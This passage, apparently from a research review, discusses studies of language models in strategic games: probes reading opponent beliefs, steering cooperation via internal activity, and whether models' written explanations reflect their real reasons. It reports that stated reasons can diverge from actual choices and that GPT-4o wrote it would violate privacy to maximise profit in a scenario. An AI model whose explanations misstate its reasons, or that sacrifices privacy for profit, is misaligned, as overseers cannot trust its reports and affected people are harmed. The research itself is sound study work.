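In Llama-3-8B, the researchers also moved the probability of cooperation from zero to 92.5 per cent by fixing the strength of one pattern of internal activity. This pattern is unlikely to represent concern for the partner, because strengthening it in the stag hunt pushed the model towards hunting hare.

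To look for beliefs inside language models, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read information about opponents from the internal activity of three open models. In repeated two-action games with random payoffs, the probes estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the language models did when asked. Across all the games, the probes did better on four of the five things the researchers tested.

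A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Sobotka and colleagues also altered the internal belief to see whether the model's choices changed. In the matrix games, the choices moved in the expected direction about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The order of the actions often interfered. Models often gave the best reply a probability above 90 per cent when it was listed first, but a much lower probability when it was listed second. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt partly corrected this. The models were told that all players wanted to maximise their points, so these failures seem to reflect a weak link between belief and action more than a different goal.

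*Persona Vectors in Games* adds that the internal patterns that control a model's behaviour partly differ from those that control what it expects others to do. Researchers may therefore be able to change a model's goals and beliefs separately, which they can't do by changing payoffs alone.

### What a model's explanation can add

A model's written reasoning can help find misreadings, such as GPT-3.5's statement that 2 points was more than 3. It can also reveal which of several goals or beliefs the model might have. For instance, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained some of its guesses against other language models, it wrote that those models would reason one step further than people.

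But a stated reason may not be the cause of the choice. Jia and colleagues describe o1 as consistently choosing the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. In their prisoner's dilemma that action is defection, and a model that reliably defected would have scored high, but o1 scored 0.14. *Persona Vectors in Games* also reports that altering a model's internal activity can make its choices and its justifications diverge.

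Asking a model for its reasons can also change the behaviour being studied, as it did with Llama-3-70B. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found only a mild effect in their games. Because the effect varies, experimenters need to measure it each time by running the same game with and without the request.

An explanation is most useful when it predicts a choice the model hasn't made. If a model's stated reason for cooperating is that its copy will do the same, it should defect in a single round against an opponent whose move is already fixed. If its stated reason is that it cares about its partner's score as much as its own, it should still cooperate in that round but defect in the third game. In MoralSim's privacy story, GPT-4o wrote that it would violate privacy to maximise potential profit. If that was the real reason, it should respect privacy when that is more profitable.
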